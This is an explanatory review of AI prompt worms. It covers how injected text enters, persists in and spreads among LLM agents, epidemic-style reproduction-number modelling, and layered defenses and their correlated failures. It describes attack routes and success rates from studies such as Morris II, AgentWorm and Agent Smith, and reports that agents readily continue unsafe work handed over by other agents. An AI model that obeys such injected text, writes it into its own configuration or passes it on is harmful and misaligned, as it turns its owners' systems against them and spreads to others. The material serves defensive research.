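# Layered Defenses Against AI Prompt Worms and the Goal of a Reproduction Number Below One

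## How prompt worms spread and what a reproduction number measures

A prompt worm is text that makes an AI agent follow its instructions and pass it, or a working copy, on to other agents. It is named after the self-copying programs that have spread across computer networks since the 1980s. Those worms are code that exploits software flaws, while a prompt worm is ordinary language that exploits how language models process what they read. Researchers have built several prompt worms in laboratories since 2024. They describe how these worms spread using a measure from epidemiology called the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of agents that one infected agent infects. In the standard model, an outbreak dies out if R is one or less and may grow if R is greater than one.

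### How received text becomes an instruction

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act. The model reads text and writes more text. The software treats parts of that output as commands to open a file, run a program or send a message, then feeds the results back to the model for the next step. One widely used example is OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenClaw has more than 40,000 active instances and supports over 50 messaging platforms. OpenClaw keeps its standing instructions, memory and add-on "skills" in text files, and loads its core instruction files into the model at the start of every session.

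An agent's context window, the single running text from which the model works, contains the owner's instructions alongside web pages the agent has fetched and messages from strangers. Language models cannot reliably tell which parts are instructions to obey and which are only data, so an attacker who gets text into the context window may be able to give the model instructions.

Security researchers call this prompt injection. According to *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026), it emerged as a concern in September 2022, and Simon Willison coined the term by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a form runs as a database command. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text to the model. Worms rely on indirect prompt injection, which appeared in 2023. The attacker plants the text in an email, a document or a web page, and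 the victim's own application fetches it.

In SQL injection, a database gives the same result every time it receives the same malicious command, whereas a language model given the same malicious prompt may comply on one run and refuse on the next. Experimenters therefore report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attack achieves whatever goal they defined. This variability also lets a defender make infection less likely without making it impossible.

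### The worm's three steps and the layers that act on them

To spread, a worm has to enter an agent, persist there and travel onward. It enters when its text reaches the context window and the model acts on it. It persists if the agent stores the text somewhere it will read again, such as a mail database or a configuration file; otherwise the infection lasts no longer than the session. It travels onward when the agent puts the text, or a pointer to it, into something that other agents read.

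Brodt and colleagues divide such attacks more finely, into seven stages, some of which concern the damage an attack does rather than its spread. That damage comes from the payload, the part of the text that steals data or runs a program. An agent can pass a worm on without running its payload.

Defenders can put safeguards, or layers, at several points on this path:

- An input filter examines incoming text before the agent's model sees it, and so acts on entry.
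- The model's own refusal acts mainly on entry, though a model may also balk later, when the text calls for a change to a file or a message to another agent.
- Write and tool restrictions limit which files the agent can change and which programs it can run. Limits on writing act on persistence; limits on running programs may stop only the payload.
- An output check inspects what the agent is about to send, and acts on onward travel.
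- Cleanup finds infected agents and restores them. It ends persistence and cuts short the time an agent has to infect others.

Some of these layers are soft, meaning they depend on a model's judgment and work only some of the time. Refusal is always soft. A write restriction can be a hard boundary, which ordinary software enforces whatever the model decides. A layer's pass-through rate is the share of infectious messages it fails to stop.

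Brodt and colleagues argue for defenses at every stage. They think the field has too often treated prompt injection as a problem that a sufficiently accurate classifier would solve. They reviewed 36 studies and incidents and found that many of the attacks passed through four or more stages (at least 21 according to the paper's abstract, at least 15 according to its introduction). Defenders might stop an attack at any stage it depends on, but we can't tell from the number of stages how often they would.

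### What R counts

An outbreak begins with one or more seeds, infections that come from the attacker directly. The agents that the seeds infect form the first generation, the agents that those infect form the next, and so on. R is the average number of new infections per infected agent from one generation to the next. In the simplest model

R = k × p

where k, the contacts, is the number of agents that one infected agent's messages reach during the whole time it is infectious, and p, the transmission probability, is the chance that one contact leaves the receiving agent infected and able to infect others.

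Suppose an infected agent reaches ten others before its owner cleans it up, and each contact has a 0.15 chance of passing the worm on. Then R is 1.5, and 100 initially infected agents lead on average to 150 new infections, then 225, then about 338, as long as uninfected agents remain plentiful. If owners clean up twice as fast, k, the number of agents reached, falls to five and R falls to 0.75, even if safeguards get no better at recognizing the worm. The same 100 agents now lead on average to 75 infections, then about 56, then 42. The threshold between these two cases is R = 1, though an outbreak above it can still die out by chance.

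R doesn't count the infections an attacker causes directly, so an attacker who keeps sending new copies of the worm will keep infecting agents however low R is. R also doesn't measure how fast the worm spreads. *Modeling R0 for Pathogens with Environmental Transmission* points out that an epidemic's growth rate depends on the time between generations of infection as well as on R.

Kermack and McKendrick (1927), in *A Contribution to the Mathematical Theory of Epidemics*, showed that an epidemic can end long before it runs out of susceptible people. They also showed that, for given rates of infection, recovery and death, there is a critical population density at or below which an introduced case starts no epidemic. They expressed this threshold as a density and did not use the reproduction number, R. That number came from demography, and Sharma, Sharma and Singh (2023), in *Etymologia*, trace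 its modern use in epidemiology to George Macdonald's malaria models of 1952. Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM applied epidemic models to computer viruses in 1991, and *Threshold Conditions for Arbitrary Cascade Models on Arbitrary Networks* counts them among the first to do so. White, Kephart and Chess (1995) later summarized the approach in *Computer Viruses*. Each infected machine has a daily chance of infecting another (the virus's birth rate) and a daily chance that its owner finds and removes the virus (the death rate). If the birth rate is lower than the death rate, the virus goes extinct. Dividing the birth rate by the death rate gives R for this model.

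Of the thousands of DOS viruses known by 1995, White and colleagues at IBM saw fewer than 10% in real incidents among the several hundred thousand PCs they monitored. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) had already attributed such scarcity partly to viruses being below the epidemic threshold. Defenses do not deserve most of the credit, which limits how much encouragement this offers to anyone hoping to contain worms with imperfect means. White and colleagues found anti-virus software very effective inside a well-run organization, but they attributed the big worldwide changes in which viruses were common to changes in the machines and operating systems people used. The Brain virus, for instance, declined when PCs stopped starting up from diskettes.

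### Morris II

In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) presented what they describe as the first worm aimed at generative AI applications. They named it Morris II after the 1988 Morris worm, which disabled a tenth of the Internet, according to Dark Reading's *Zero-Click GenAI Worm Spreads Malware, Poisoning Models*.

The study's January 2025 revision tested laboratory email assistants on 2,000 real messages belonging to 20 employees of the energy company Enron. Each assistant drafted emails using older messages retrieved from its user's mailbox. If it retrieved a message containing the worm, it could copy the worm and some of the user's private data into the new draft. The recipient's assistant then stored that email and became a new host. When assistants retrieved 20 emails per draft, the whole sequence worked about 20% of the time for replies and expansions of a user's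 draft, and less often for new emails written from a subject line alone. Cohen and colleagues interpreted this as one new host for every five emails.

That result shows that a transmission probability means little without a number of contacts. Suppose p is 0.2 and every email goes to a different uninfected person with the same kind of assistant. An assistant that sends three emails before cleanup has an R of 0.6, and one that sends fifty has an R of 10.

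A separate test measured how reliably the worm copied itself from agent to agent, assuming it was retrieved each time. The worm reproduced both itself and its payload more than 90% of the time up to the eleventh hop. By the twentieth hop, the rate had dropped to between 40% and 80%, depending on how many emails were in the model's context.

The paper calls the worm "zero-click" because it can spread without anyone clicking a link or attachment. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) stresses that the worm does depend on an application that stores incoming mail and later feeds it to the model automatically. The 2026 paper treats Morris II as proof that such a worm is feasible, not as one observed on public email systems.

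### AgentWorm

The Morris II researchers wrote simple email assistants for their study. Zhang and colleagues attacked unmodified OpenClaw in its default configuration. (Their paper first circulated as ClawWorm, and *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), a later study of similar attacks, cites it by that name.) They ran several instances on one machine. The instances shared no files and communicated through a relay that imitated a messaging channel. The team scripted the seed infection and did not intervene after that.

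The worm could reach a new agent by three routes: a link to a web page, a third-party skill from OpenClaw's public marketplace, or a direct message. It carried one of three payloads, and the agents ran on one of five language models. There were 50 trials of each combination, for a total of 2,250, or 450 per model.

Zhang and colleagues scored each trial on persistence, execution and propagation. For persistence, they checked whether the worm was in the target's core configuration file. For execution, they restarted the agent and looked for the traces a working payload leaves on the machine. For propagation, they sent the agent a harmless prompt in a fresh channel and checked whether its answer contained the worm. A trial counted as an overall success only if it passed all three tests.

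| Model | Overall success | Persistence | Propagation | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| GLM-5 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Minimax-M2.5 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

The worm's aggregate success rate was 0.63, but it varied by route, from 0.82 for skills to 0.55 for direct messages and 0.51 for web links. The worm also spread beyond the first victim, averaging 4.8 hops through skills, 4.1 through web links and 3.0 through direct messages in 90 test chains of up to five hops. The direct messages lost precision as each model reworded them. A version adapted to Hermes Agent, a separately developed framework, had a success rate of 0.57 over 60 trials.

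The overall success rate differs from p because it counts only cases where the payload ran, and a worm can spread without that. Kimi-K2.5 often blocked the payload but still sent the worm on, which Zhang and colleagues compare to being an asymptomatic carrier. For that model, the propagation score of 0.55 is probably the better estimate of p. A "contact" in these trials was also defined generously, as up to three attempts of up to eight conversational turns each. On the first attempt alone, overall success with Kimi-K2.5 was 0.22.

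Zhang and colleagues calculate reproduction numbers of 4.20 for Minimax-M2.5 and 2.00 for Kimi-K2.5 by multiplying the success rate for each model by an assumed five contacts. These numbers count infections per cycle of interaction, not over the whole infection. The paper's threshold ratio does account for the length of an infection, and it ranges from 21 to 32 across the models if operators clean up 5% of infected agents per cycle.

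It is unclear how much of this would carry over to a public network. Zhang and colleagues expect slower spread and lower success per hop there, because real channels are full of other messages, people may notice an odd request to change a configuration, and some operators tighten the default settings. But their attack used fixed templates, and an attacker who kept revising the text might do better. The success rates are more useful for comparing models and routes than for forecasting an outbreak. The study also tested defenses, one of which stopped the worm completely.

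A threshold appeals to defenders because reaching it doesn't require any single safeguard to be perfect. In an illustrative case with five contacts over a whole infection and a transmission probability of 0.40, R is 2, and halving either figure would bring it down to one. Several mediocre safeguards might achieve that together. But they might also share a weakness, so that a message that gets past one gets past them all, and attackers have every reason to look for such a message. This leaves open whether R below one is the right goal for imperfect layers.

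## The case for imperfect layers that keep R below one

The argument for imperfect layers starts from the admission that nobody knows how to build a useful agent that never obeys text it should have ignored. Wang and Saxena (2026) explain why in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, a study of AI agents that trade shares. A patch can make a machine immune to a classic worm but can't make an agent immune to a prompt worm, because the prompt worm relies on the same readiness to follow instructions that makes the agent useful.

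Advocates of layering reply that a worm can keep spreading only if each infected agent infects, on average, at least one other. If an owner cleans up an infected agent before it infects another, that branch of the outbreak ends. Defenders therefore need only enough safeguards to hold R below one, even if each safeguard is imperfect.

Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, make a similar argument about agents that go wrong by accident. They separate how often a first agent misbehaves from how far the misbehavior spreads, and propose that a whole population can fail when spread outpaces correction. They tested four model configurations on 20 scenarios. On normal tasks, agents took prohibited actions in 0–5% of runs, depending on the configuration. When the researchers gave an agent a record of unsafe work already under way and told it to continue,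 the range was 40–95%. An agent that rarely misbehaves on its own may therefore still readily continue another agent's misbehavior, and preventing first failures does not remove that risk. Wu and colleagues tested only single handoffs, using unsafe records they had generated, so they did not observe an outbreak. They recommend training agents to resist and recover from bad influence, and closing unintended communication paths.

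### Multiplying the layers

The formula R = k × p adds p once for each of an infected agent's k contacts. Averages add this way even if the contacts are not independent.

Layers act on p. Let p0 be the transmission probability with no defenses at all. Take the messages that would have infected an undefended agent, and let f1 be the share of them that the first layer lets through. Let f2 be the share of the remaining messages that the second layer lets through, and so on. Then

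p = p0 × f1 × f2 × f3 × …

The formula is exact as long as each pass-through rate counts only messages that the earlier layers failed to stop.

The most susceptible model in the AgentWorm trials, Minimax-M2.5, had an attack success rate of 0.84. Suppose an infected agent reaches five others before cleanup, and that several layers of defense each let through 60% of the infectious messages they receive. Any one of these layers would be a poor product on its own.

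| Layers | Transmission probability p | R | Chance that one seed starts a lasting outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 4.20 | over 99% |
| One | 0.50 | 2.52 | 96% |
| Two | 0.30 | 1.51 | 69% |
| Three | 0.18 | 0.91 | 0% |

Three such layers let through 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216 of the messages, and R falls from 4.2 to 0.91. The drop in R from the first row to the last comes entirely from adding layers of the same strength. (The last column comes from the branching process described below.)

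The margin is thin, though. Three equal layers keep R below one only if each lets through no more than about 62% of the messages that reach it, and at 65% R would be 1.15. The example also assumes that the layers fail independently. If the third layer let through 90% of the messages that got past the other two, R would be 1.36. Five contacts is also a modest number for a whole infection, since Zhang and colleagues assumed five in every cycle of interaction.

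A single soft layer can sometimes do much better than 60%. *Mind Viruses* (2026) added one paragraph to agents' standing instructions, warning them not to comply with any request that also asked to be passed on. The researchers then ran an evolutionary search for payloads that would beat the warning, giving the search full transcripts of its failed attempts. After 15 rounds and more than 150 payloads, none had spread beyond one hop. A few agents agreed to carry out the requested action but refused to pass the request on. Those agents add nothing to R, even though the attacker got what he wanted from them. One search can't rule out a better payload, but the result shows that a layer can suppress spread without fully suppressing harm.

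The same reasoning applies when a worm can spread by several routes. *Compositional Threat Analysis* works through an example with two classes of agent that infect each other. With invented values, the overall reproduction number is 1.092. Isolation from outside contacts and limits on persistence reduce it to 0.381, so some transmission continues, but too little to sustain an outbreak.

### Why an outbreak below the threshold ends

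A worm with R below one eventually dies out, though a lucky run of infections may keep it going for a while. Starting from one seed, the average number of newly infected agents in generation n is R^n. The chance that the generation contains any newly infected agents cannot be larger than that average. With R at 0.91, the chance that the worm is still spreading after 30 generations is at most about 6%, and it keeps shrinking toward zero.

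To cover cases above the threshold as well, Wang and Saxena use a Galton–Watson branching process, a model that dates from nineteenth-century work on the survival of family names. Each infected agent has k contacts and infects each of them independently with probability p. Let q be the chance that the whole line of infections descending from one agent eventually dies out. There are two ways for a given contact to contribute nothing lasting. The contact may escape infection, which has probability 1 − p, or it may become infected and have its own line die out, which has probability p × q. The original agent's line dies out only if one or the other happens for all k contacts, so

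q = (1 − p + pq)^k

The chance of extinction is the smallest value of q between 0 and 1 that satisfies this equation. Setting q to 1 always works, because the right-hand side is then also 1. If k × p is one or less, q = 1 is the only solution and extinction is certain, except in the trivial case where every agent always infects exactly one other. If k × p is greater than one, there is also a smaller solution. In the two-layer row of the table, q is about 0.31, so a seed's line has about a 69% chance of never dying out.

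A "lasting" outbreak in this model goes on forever because the model never runs low on uninfected agents. Real populations are finite, and Wang and Saxena apply the model only to the early phase of spread. They also assume that contacts branch like a tree, so two infected agents don't keep reaching the same third one. Every agent in the model has the same number of contacts, but in the simulation in *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), a few agents did most of the spreading.

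Below the threshold, the average size of an outbreak is easy to work out. One seed leads on average to R infections in the next generation, R × R in the one after that, and so on. Counting the seed, the total is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R)

That comes to about 11 agents per seed at R = 0.91, two at 0.5, and 100 at 0.99. Defenders therefore have good reason to keep adding layers after R falls below one. In the worked example, a fourth 60% layer would lower R to 0.54 and shrink the average outbreak from about 11 agents to just over two.

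Outbreak size also varies widely around its average when R is close to one. With three layers and five contacts, about 37% of seeds infect nobody, and the standard deviation of outbreak size is around 30 agents. An operator who saw a hundred agents infected in one incident could not conclude from that alone that R had risen above one.

White and colleagues described the same pattern for computer viruses. In a simulation of 100 machines, they set the rate at which a virus infected new machines 10% below the rate at which owners removed it. Very small outbreaks occurred and then died out. They expected viruses from outside to get through each organization's leaky boundary sooner or later, and they counted each entry as the start of an incident. Safeguards inside the boundary could not prevent entries but could keep the incidents small.

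The strongest reason for making R = 1 the target is that below this threshold, damage is proportional to the attacker's effort. At R = 0.91, an attacker who plants 1,000 seeds in a large population gets about 11,000 infected agents, and has to plant another 1,000 to get another 11,000. Above the threshold, a single seed may be enough to infect much of the population. An attacker with a large budget can still do great harm below the threshold, but only by planting many seeds.

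### Fewer contacts or more resistant models

Because R is a product, defenders can lower it by making agents harder to infect or by letting each infected agent reach fewer others. Wang and Saxena used their model to calculate how many contacts different AI models could tolerate. In their model, k is a channel's fan-out, the number of agents that read each message or post. For p they used published success rates for indirect prompt injection, mostly from the LivePI tests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was the most resistant model in those tests, and the attacks succeeded against it 10.7% of the time.

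| Model | Injection success rate, used as p | Smallest fan-out with R above 1 | Outbreak chance, fan-out 5 | Fan-out 10 | Fan-out 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.7% | 10 | 0% | 14% | 85% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 27.2% | 4 | 57% | 95% | over 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.6% | 4 | 67% | 97% | over 99% |

Even for the most resistant model, a fan-out of 10 crosses the threshold, and at 20 a single seed has an 85% chance of starting an outbreak. These figures probably overstate the danger from the attacks tested. An injection succeeds if the agent does what the attacker wants, but a worm also needs the agent to pass it on. Wang and Saxena therefore treat the published rates as upper reference points for p. If agents passed the worm on after only half of the successful injections, the critical fan-out for Claude Opus 4.6 would be 19.

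Wang and Saxena conclude that hardening the model and limiting fan-out trade off one for one, so a model that is ten times harder to infect gains nothing if its messages reach ten times as many agents. This matters most on broadcast channels, where every agent reads every post and fan-out grows with the population. On a forum of 1,001 agents, each post has 1,000 readers, so holding R at one or below would require a transmission probability of no more than 0.001. Reducing the probability from 0.84 to that level would take 14 independent soft layers that each let 60% of attacks through. Limiting how many agents can read each post would be far simpler.

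Some contacts are also easy to remove because nobody wanted them. Wu and colleagues examined public software for testing AI agents and found that supposedly separate test runs could sometimes communicate. In one case, two runs of a coding agent shared a default network, and the researchers passed fresh information from one to the other using only the agent's ordinary tools. Switching off the receiver's network connection blocked the transfer, and the receiver could still work locally. This removes the contact regardless of how the model would have responded to the message. Most contacts are harder to remove, since an assistant that can email only three people a day is much less useful.

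k and p are interchangeable only in their effect on R. For a given R above one, a worm with a few dependable contacts is more likely to take off than a worm with many unreliable ones. Takashita (2026), in *Reachability, Not Observation*, found this pattern in a simulation of a different kind of reproduction, in which agents start new agents with the same tools. Each agent made a fixed number of attempts, and supervising software approved each attempt with a fixed probability. Takashita counted a population as escaped if it reached 100,000 agents.

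| Average number of new agents per agent | Escaped, 2 attempts each | 4 attempts each | 8 attempts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.1 | 33% | 23% | 21% |
| 1.5 | 89% | 72% | 65% |

In all three columns, the threshold falls between an average of 0.9, where nothing escapes, and 1.1, where a fifth to a third of populations do. The columns differ because, at the same average, two likely attempts both fail less often than eight unlikely attempts all fail. These results closely match the branching formula because Takashita programmed the simulation with the formula's assumptions. They confirm the arithmetic but are not evidence about how real agents behave.

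For this kind of spread, if each agent makes b attempts, the supervising software must approve no more than one in b to keep R from exceeding one. With eight attempts per agent, even an approval system that rejects 80% of requests lets through an average of 1.6 per agent.

### Trading resistance against recovery

Faster cleanup also lowers R. *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng et al., 2024), one of the earliest studies of contagion among AI agents, works out how fast cleanup has to be. The attack used a doctored image instead of text. The researchers simulated up to a million agents chatting in random pairs, all running on LLaVA-1.5, an open model that can read pictures. In each round, one agent in each pair asked a question and sent an image from its memory, and the other answered and stored the image. After the researchers placed the doctored image in one agent's memory, it infected nearly all of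 the million agents within 27 to 31 rounds.

Gu and colleagues described the spread with two rates. An infected questioner infects its partner with probability β, and an infected agent recovers in any given round with probability γ. If c is the share of agents carrying the image, then c changes over time according to

dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

The first term counts new infections. A chat produces one only if the questioner carries the image, the answerer doesn't, and transmission succeeds. The division by two is there because a population of N agents has only N/2 chats per round. The second term counts recoveries. When the image is still rare, 1 − c is close to one, and infections outnumber recoveries only if β/2 is greater than γ. So the outbreak dies out if

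β ≤ 2γ

The infection rate must be at most twice the recovery rate. Counting contacts gives the same condition. An infected agent stays infected for 1/γ rounds on average and asks the questions in half of them, so R = β/(2γ), and the condition is R ≤ 1. The factor of two comes from the rules of the chat and would be different in another setting.

The condition lets a defender make up for weak resistance with fast recovery. If infected questioners succeed 80% of the time, 40% of infected agents must recover in each round. If the success rate falls to 20%, a recovery rate of 10% is enough. Gu and colleagues called any defense that meets the condition provable, but they left open how to build a practical one. Their proof applies once the two rates meet the condition, and it assumes that they continue to meet it.

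AgentWorm gives some idea of how demanding this is. Zhang and colleagues plotted a scenario in which operators clean up half of the infected agents per cycle instead of 5%. By their formula, this lowers the threshold ratio from above 20 for every model to between 1.6 and 2.4. Every model they tested would still be above the threshold unless transmission also fell. The formula implies that p would have to be 0.2 or less, which the three 60% layers in the earlier example would just achieve. With only 5% cleaned up per cycle, p would have to be about 0.01, and three such layers would fall far short.

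### What partial success buys above the threshold

Defenders may lower R a long way without reaching one, but this still makes escape much less likely. In Takashita's figures, with eight attempts per agent, the share of populations that escape falls from 97% at an R of 3 to 65% at 1.5 and 21% at 1.1. Takashita says that above the threshold, denying requests one by one does not contain the population, however many requests the software refuses, and he is right that it does not guarantee containment.

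A lower R also gives defenders more time. An average outbreak that starts from one infected agent passes 10,000 agents in about seven generations at R = 4, 13 at R = 2 and 20 at R = 1.5, as long as uninfected agents remain plentiful. If a generation lasts a day, cutting R from 4 to 2 gives defenders about six more days to notice the worm and write a filter for it. If a generation lasts a minute, they gain about six minutes, which only an automatic response could use. The gain doesn't grow much with the size of the population, because each doubling of the number of agents to infect adds the same small number of generations. In Gu and colleagues' model, with certain transmission and no recovery, infecting a billion agents takes only about 14 more rounds than infecting a million.

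A lower R also means fewer agents are infected at any one time. In models where agents can catch the worm again after cleanup, the outbreak levels off when new infections balance recoveries. In Gu and colleagues' equation, that level is 1 − 2γ/β, or 1 − 1/R, so three quarters of agents are infected when R is 4 and half when R is 2. In the AgentWorm projection, raising cleanup from 5% to 50% per cycle would lower the level from at least 95% of agents to between 37% and 58%, depending on the model, which is still too high to count as containment.

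A hard cap can contain spread even when R is above one. Takashita simulated agents that each started two others on average, and these populations escaped 90% of the time when nothing limited their total size. When he capped the total at 4,096 agent activations, none escaped. The cap works because a population can't reach 100,000 agents on 4,096 activations, and it needs no estimate of R. However, it also stops legitimate work once the activations run out, and unwanted agents may have used up to 4,096 of them by then.

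Without a cap, an attacker can overcome the improved odds above the threshold by trying repeatedly. At a fan-out of 10, a single seed has only a 14% chance of starting an outbreak with Wang and Saxena's most resistant model, but the chance that at least one of ten independent seeds would start one is 78%.

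## The objection that layers built on one model fail together

The 78% figure for ten seeds holds only if the seeds succeed or fail independently of one another, and the three-layer example depends on the same being true of its layers. Independence is doubtful in both cases when everything runs on one base model. Suppose a company uses one language model to run an agent, to filter the agent's incoming messages, and to judge whether to approve or block each action the agent plans. The agent, filter and judge all have the same training, so wording that convinces the agent that an instruction is legitimate may well convince the other two, in which case the three layers stop it no better than one would.

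Repetition makes this worse, because text that got past one agent's defenses travels on, more or less intact, to other agents with the same model and defenses. Its success against the first agent is good evidence that it will succeed against the next. Defenders could measure every layer correctly, calculate an R well below one, and still face a text that infects nearly every agent. *Compositional Threat Analysis* lists correlated exposure among the reasons a dormant instruction in a widely used agent component could do unusual damage, and Wu and colleagues warn that shared model versions can make failures cluster.

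Layers built on one model can fail together, so that one message defeats several of the safeguards around a single agent. This raises the transmission probability p. Agents can also fail together, so that a message that infects one will probably infect the next. Even a correct average p is then misleading, because p varies from text to text.

### Dependence between layers

In the three-layer example, layers that each let through 60% lowered R from 4.2 to 0.91. Now suppose that a share c of infectious messages exploits a weakness common to all three layers and gets past all of them. Against the rest, the layers fail independently, and each lets through a share g. If each layer still lets through 60% overall, then

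c + (1 − c)g = 0.6, so g = (0.6 − c) / (1 − c)

The share of infectious messages that gets past all three layers is

c + (1 − c)g³

and R is 4.2 times that share. With c at 0.06, g is 0.54 / 0.94, or about 0.574. Its cube is 0.190, and multiplying by 0.94 gives 0.178. Adding the 0.06 brings the total to 0.238, and 4.2 × 0.238 = 1.00.

| Share of contacts with a common cause (c) | Pass-through rate of each layer otherwise (g) | Share that gets past all three | R |
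|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.600 | 0.216 | 0.91 |
| 6% | 0.574 | 0.238 | 1.00 |
| 18% | 0.512 | 0.290 | 1.22 |
| 60% | 0 | 0.600 | 2.52 |

A common cause of failure in 6% of contacts removes the whole margin below one, and 18% puts R well above one. In the bottom row, the three layers together block no more than one layer would. Testing each layer on its own would not reveal the difference between these rows, since every layer lets through 60% in all of them. Even weak dependence is enough to remove the margin. At 6%, the correlation between any two layers is only about 0.04, on a scale where 0 means no correlation and 1 means they always fail together.

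Adding layers also helps less than it seemed to. Messages that exploit the common weakness get past any number of layers that have it, so R can't fall below 4.2 × c. With c at 0.18, a fourth layer would bring R down to 0.99, compared with 0.54 if the layers were independent. If c is above about 0.24, no number of such layers can bring R below 1.

Even if separate teams built the layers from scratch, with no shared code or training, the layers' failures would still be somewhat dependent. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proved this outside security, in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. Engineers had hoped to make critical software, such as flight control, more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and letting the programs vote, on the assumption that the programs would fail independently.

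Eckhardt and Lee imagined the whole population of programs that teams might write, and defined θ(x) as the proportion of them that would fail on input x. This is a measure of how difficult the input is. Two programs picked at random both fail on that particular input with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs, the probability that both fail is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E means the average over inputs and Var the variance, which measures how much difficulty differs from one input to another. The first term on the right is what independence would give. The variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if all the inputs that occur in practice are equally difficult. Programs therefore fail together more often than independence predicts, even if no team ever spoke to another. When one program fails, the input was probably a hard one, which makes it more likely that the other program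 failed too.

The effect can be large. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give an invented example in which every program handles 99% of inputs correctly and the remaining inputs vary in difficulty. A randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail about three times in 100,000. The correct figure is 0.37%, about 110 times higher. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's own hypothetical cases, a voting system needs 17 programs to reach a reliability that the independence assumption would promise with five. (Layers against a worm work differently, since any one of them can stop a message, so the number 17 does not carry over.)

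Malicious messages also differ in how hard they are to catch. Suppose that half of the infectious messages are crude and get past any given layer 40% of the time, while the other half are subtle and get past it 80% of the time. Each layer still lets through 60% on average, and the layers fail independently against any particular message. All three let through 0.4³ = 0.064 of the crude messages and 0.8³ = 0.512 of the subtle ones, or 0.288 overall, which gives an R of 1.21. A common cause of failure in 18% of contacts would give about the same R, even though these layers share no defect.

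### Dependence between agents

Even 1.21 is too optimistic if subtle messages stay subtle as they spread. Infected agents copy the text they received, so a text that evades defenses well may keep that advantage at every hop. An average over texts can then greatly understate the spread.

Suppose that 5% of worm texts defeat every layer and spread with an R of 4.2, while the other 95% spread with an R of 0.5. The average R is 0.05 × 4.2 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.685, which is below one. But each text keeps its own R as it spreads. A seed with a strong text leads to an average of 4.2⁵, or about 1,307, infections in the fifth generation, and a seed with a weak text leads to 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. The expected number for a randomly chosen text is therefore 0.05 × 1,307 + 0.95 × 0.03, or about 65. Raising the average R to the fifth power would give only 0.15.

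| Generation | Expected infections, using the average R | Expected infections, with each text keeping its own R | Share of those infections that carry a strong text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 31% |
| 2 | 0.47 | 1.12 | 79% |
| 3 | 0.32 | 3.82 | 97% |
| 4 | 0.22 | 15.6 | over 99% |
| 5 | 0.15 | 65.4 | over 99% |

Averaging R before multiplying gives too low a figure, because the average of R² exceeds the square of the average R by the variance of R. This is Eckhardt and Lee's identity again, with reproduction numbers in place of difficulties. The variance here is 0.65, which is the gap between 0.47 and 1.12 in the second generation. The gap keeps growing in later generations because strong texts cause a growing share of the infections.

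The two methods agree on the first generation, so an experiment that measured a single hop over a representative mixture of texts would return 0.69 and give no warning. Past incidents might not give one either, because about 95 of every 100 seeds would lead to small outbreaks that average two agents and end on their own. A defender who had dealt with ten seeds would have had a 60% chance of never meeting a strong text.

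Averaging first is correct if success at one hop doesn't affect the chance of success at the next. That could happen if each agent rewrote the text so thoroughly that the copy's strength didn't depend on the original's. Real worms probably fall between full inheritance of strength and none, since direct messages in the AgentWorm trials lost precision as models reworded them. Even a little inheritance matters, though. Suppose a copy keeps its original's strength one time in six, and otherwise has the same 5% chance of being strong as any new text. If we treat strong and weak texts as two classes of infection, the long-run growth factor per generation is almost exactly one.

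Wu and colleagues' model averages in this way. A recipient's chance of going along depends on the kind of unsafe state it receives, for instance whether the record contains a complete action ready to carry out. Their formula for R averages that chance over the kinds and multiplies by the number of handoffs. The result is right if each handoff draws the kind afresh, but too low if the kind persists from one handoff to the next. They do keep different families of models separate. They also say that shared causes of failure can shift the threshold, so R should be estimated in a deployed system rather than read off a one-step test.

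*Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Wang, 2026) describes a related problem in systems where agents start other agents and decide which of them may take irreversible actions. Suppose that half of the candidates are harmless and the other half cause harm with probability 2r. A monitor that reports a risk of r for every candidate is right on average. But if the parent agent can tell the two groups apart and gives permission only to the risky half, the risk among the agents that act is 2r. As a worm spreads, strong texts become more common through a similar selection effect, even though nobody chooses them. In the example above, only 5% of seeds carry a strong text, but 97% of third-generation infections do.

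### Monoculture and the floor under the risk

A worm's text keeps working from hop to hop partly because each agent is so much like the last. Security researchers made this monoculture argument about ordinary computers long before prompt worms existed. In *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, Littlewood and Strigini (2004) cite the often repeated observation that a lack of diversity among networked computers lets attacks spread widely, and say that several Internet worms had demonstrated it. By then researchers had proposed ways to make copies of the same software differ, such as compiling programs with random differences, generating variants of operating-system modules, and choosing at random among equivalent components during installation.

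Running agents on different base models could bring a prompt worm's R below one. Suppose an undefended population is split equally among five models and mixes at random, and a text infects agents on one model 84% of the time and never infects the others. On average, only one of an infected agent's five contacts is vulnerable, so R is 0.84, compared with 4.2 if every agent ran the vulnerable model. If the text works equally well on a second model, R is 1.68. Diversity therefore helps only as far as the models' weaknesses differ, and the worm in the AgentWorm trials succeeded against all five models tested. Random mixing is also a generous assumption, because a company may run a single model throughout, and a worm could then spread inside it as if there were no diversity.

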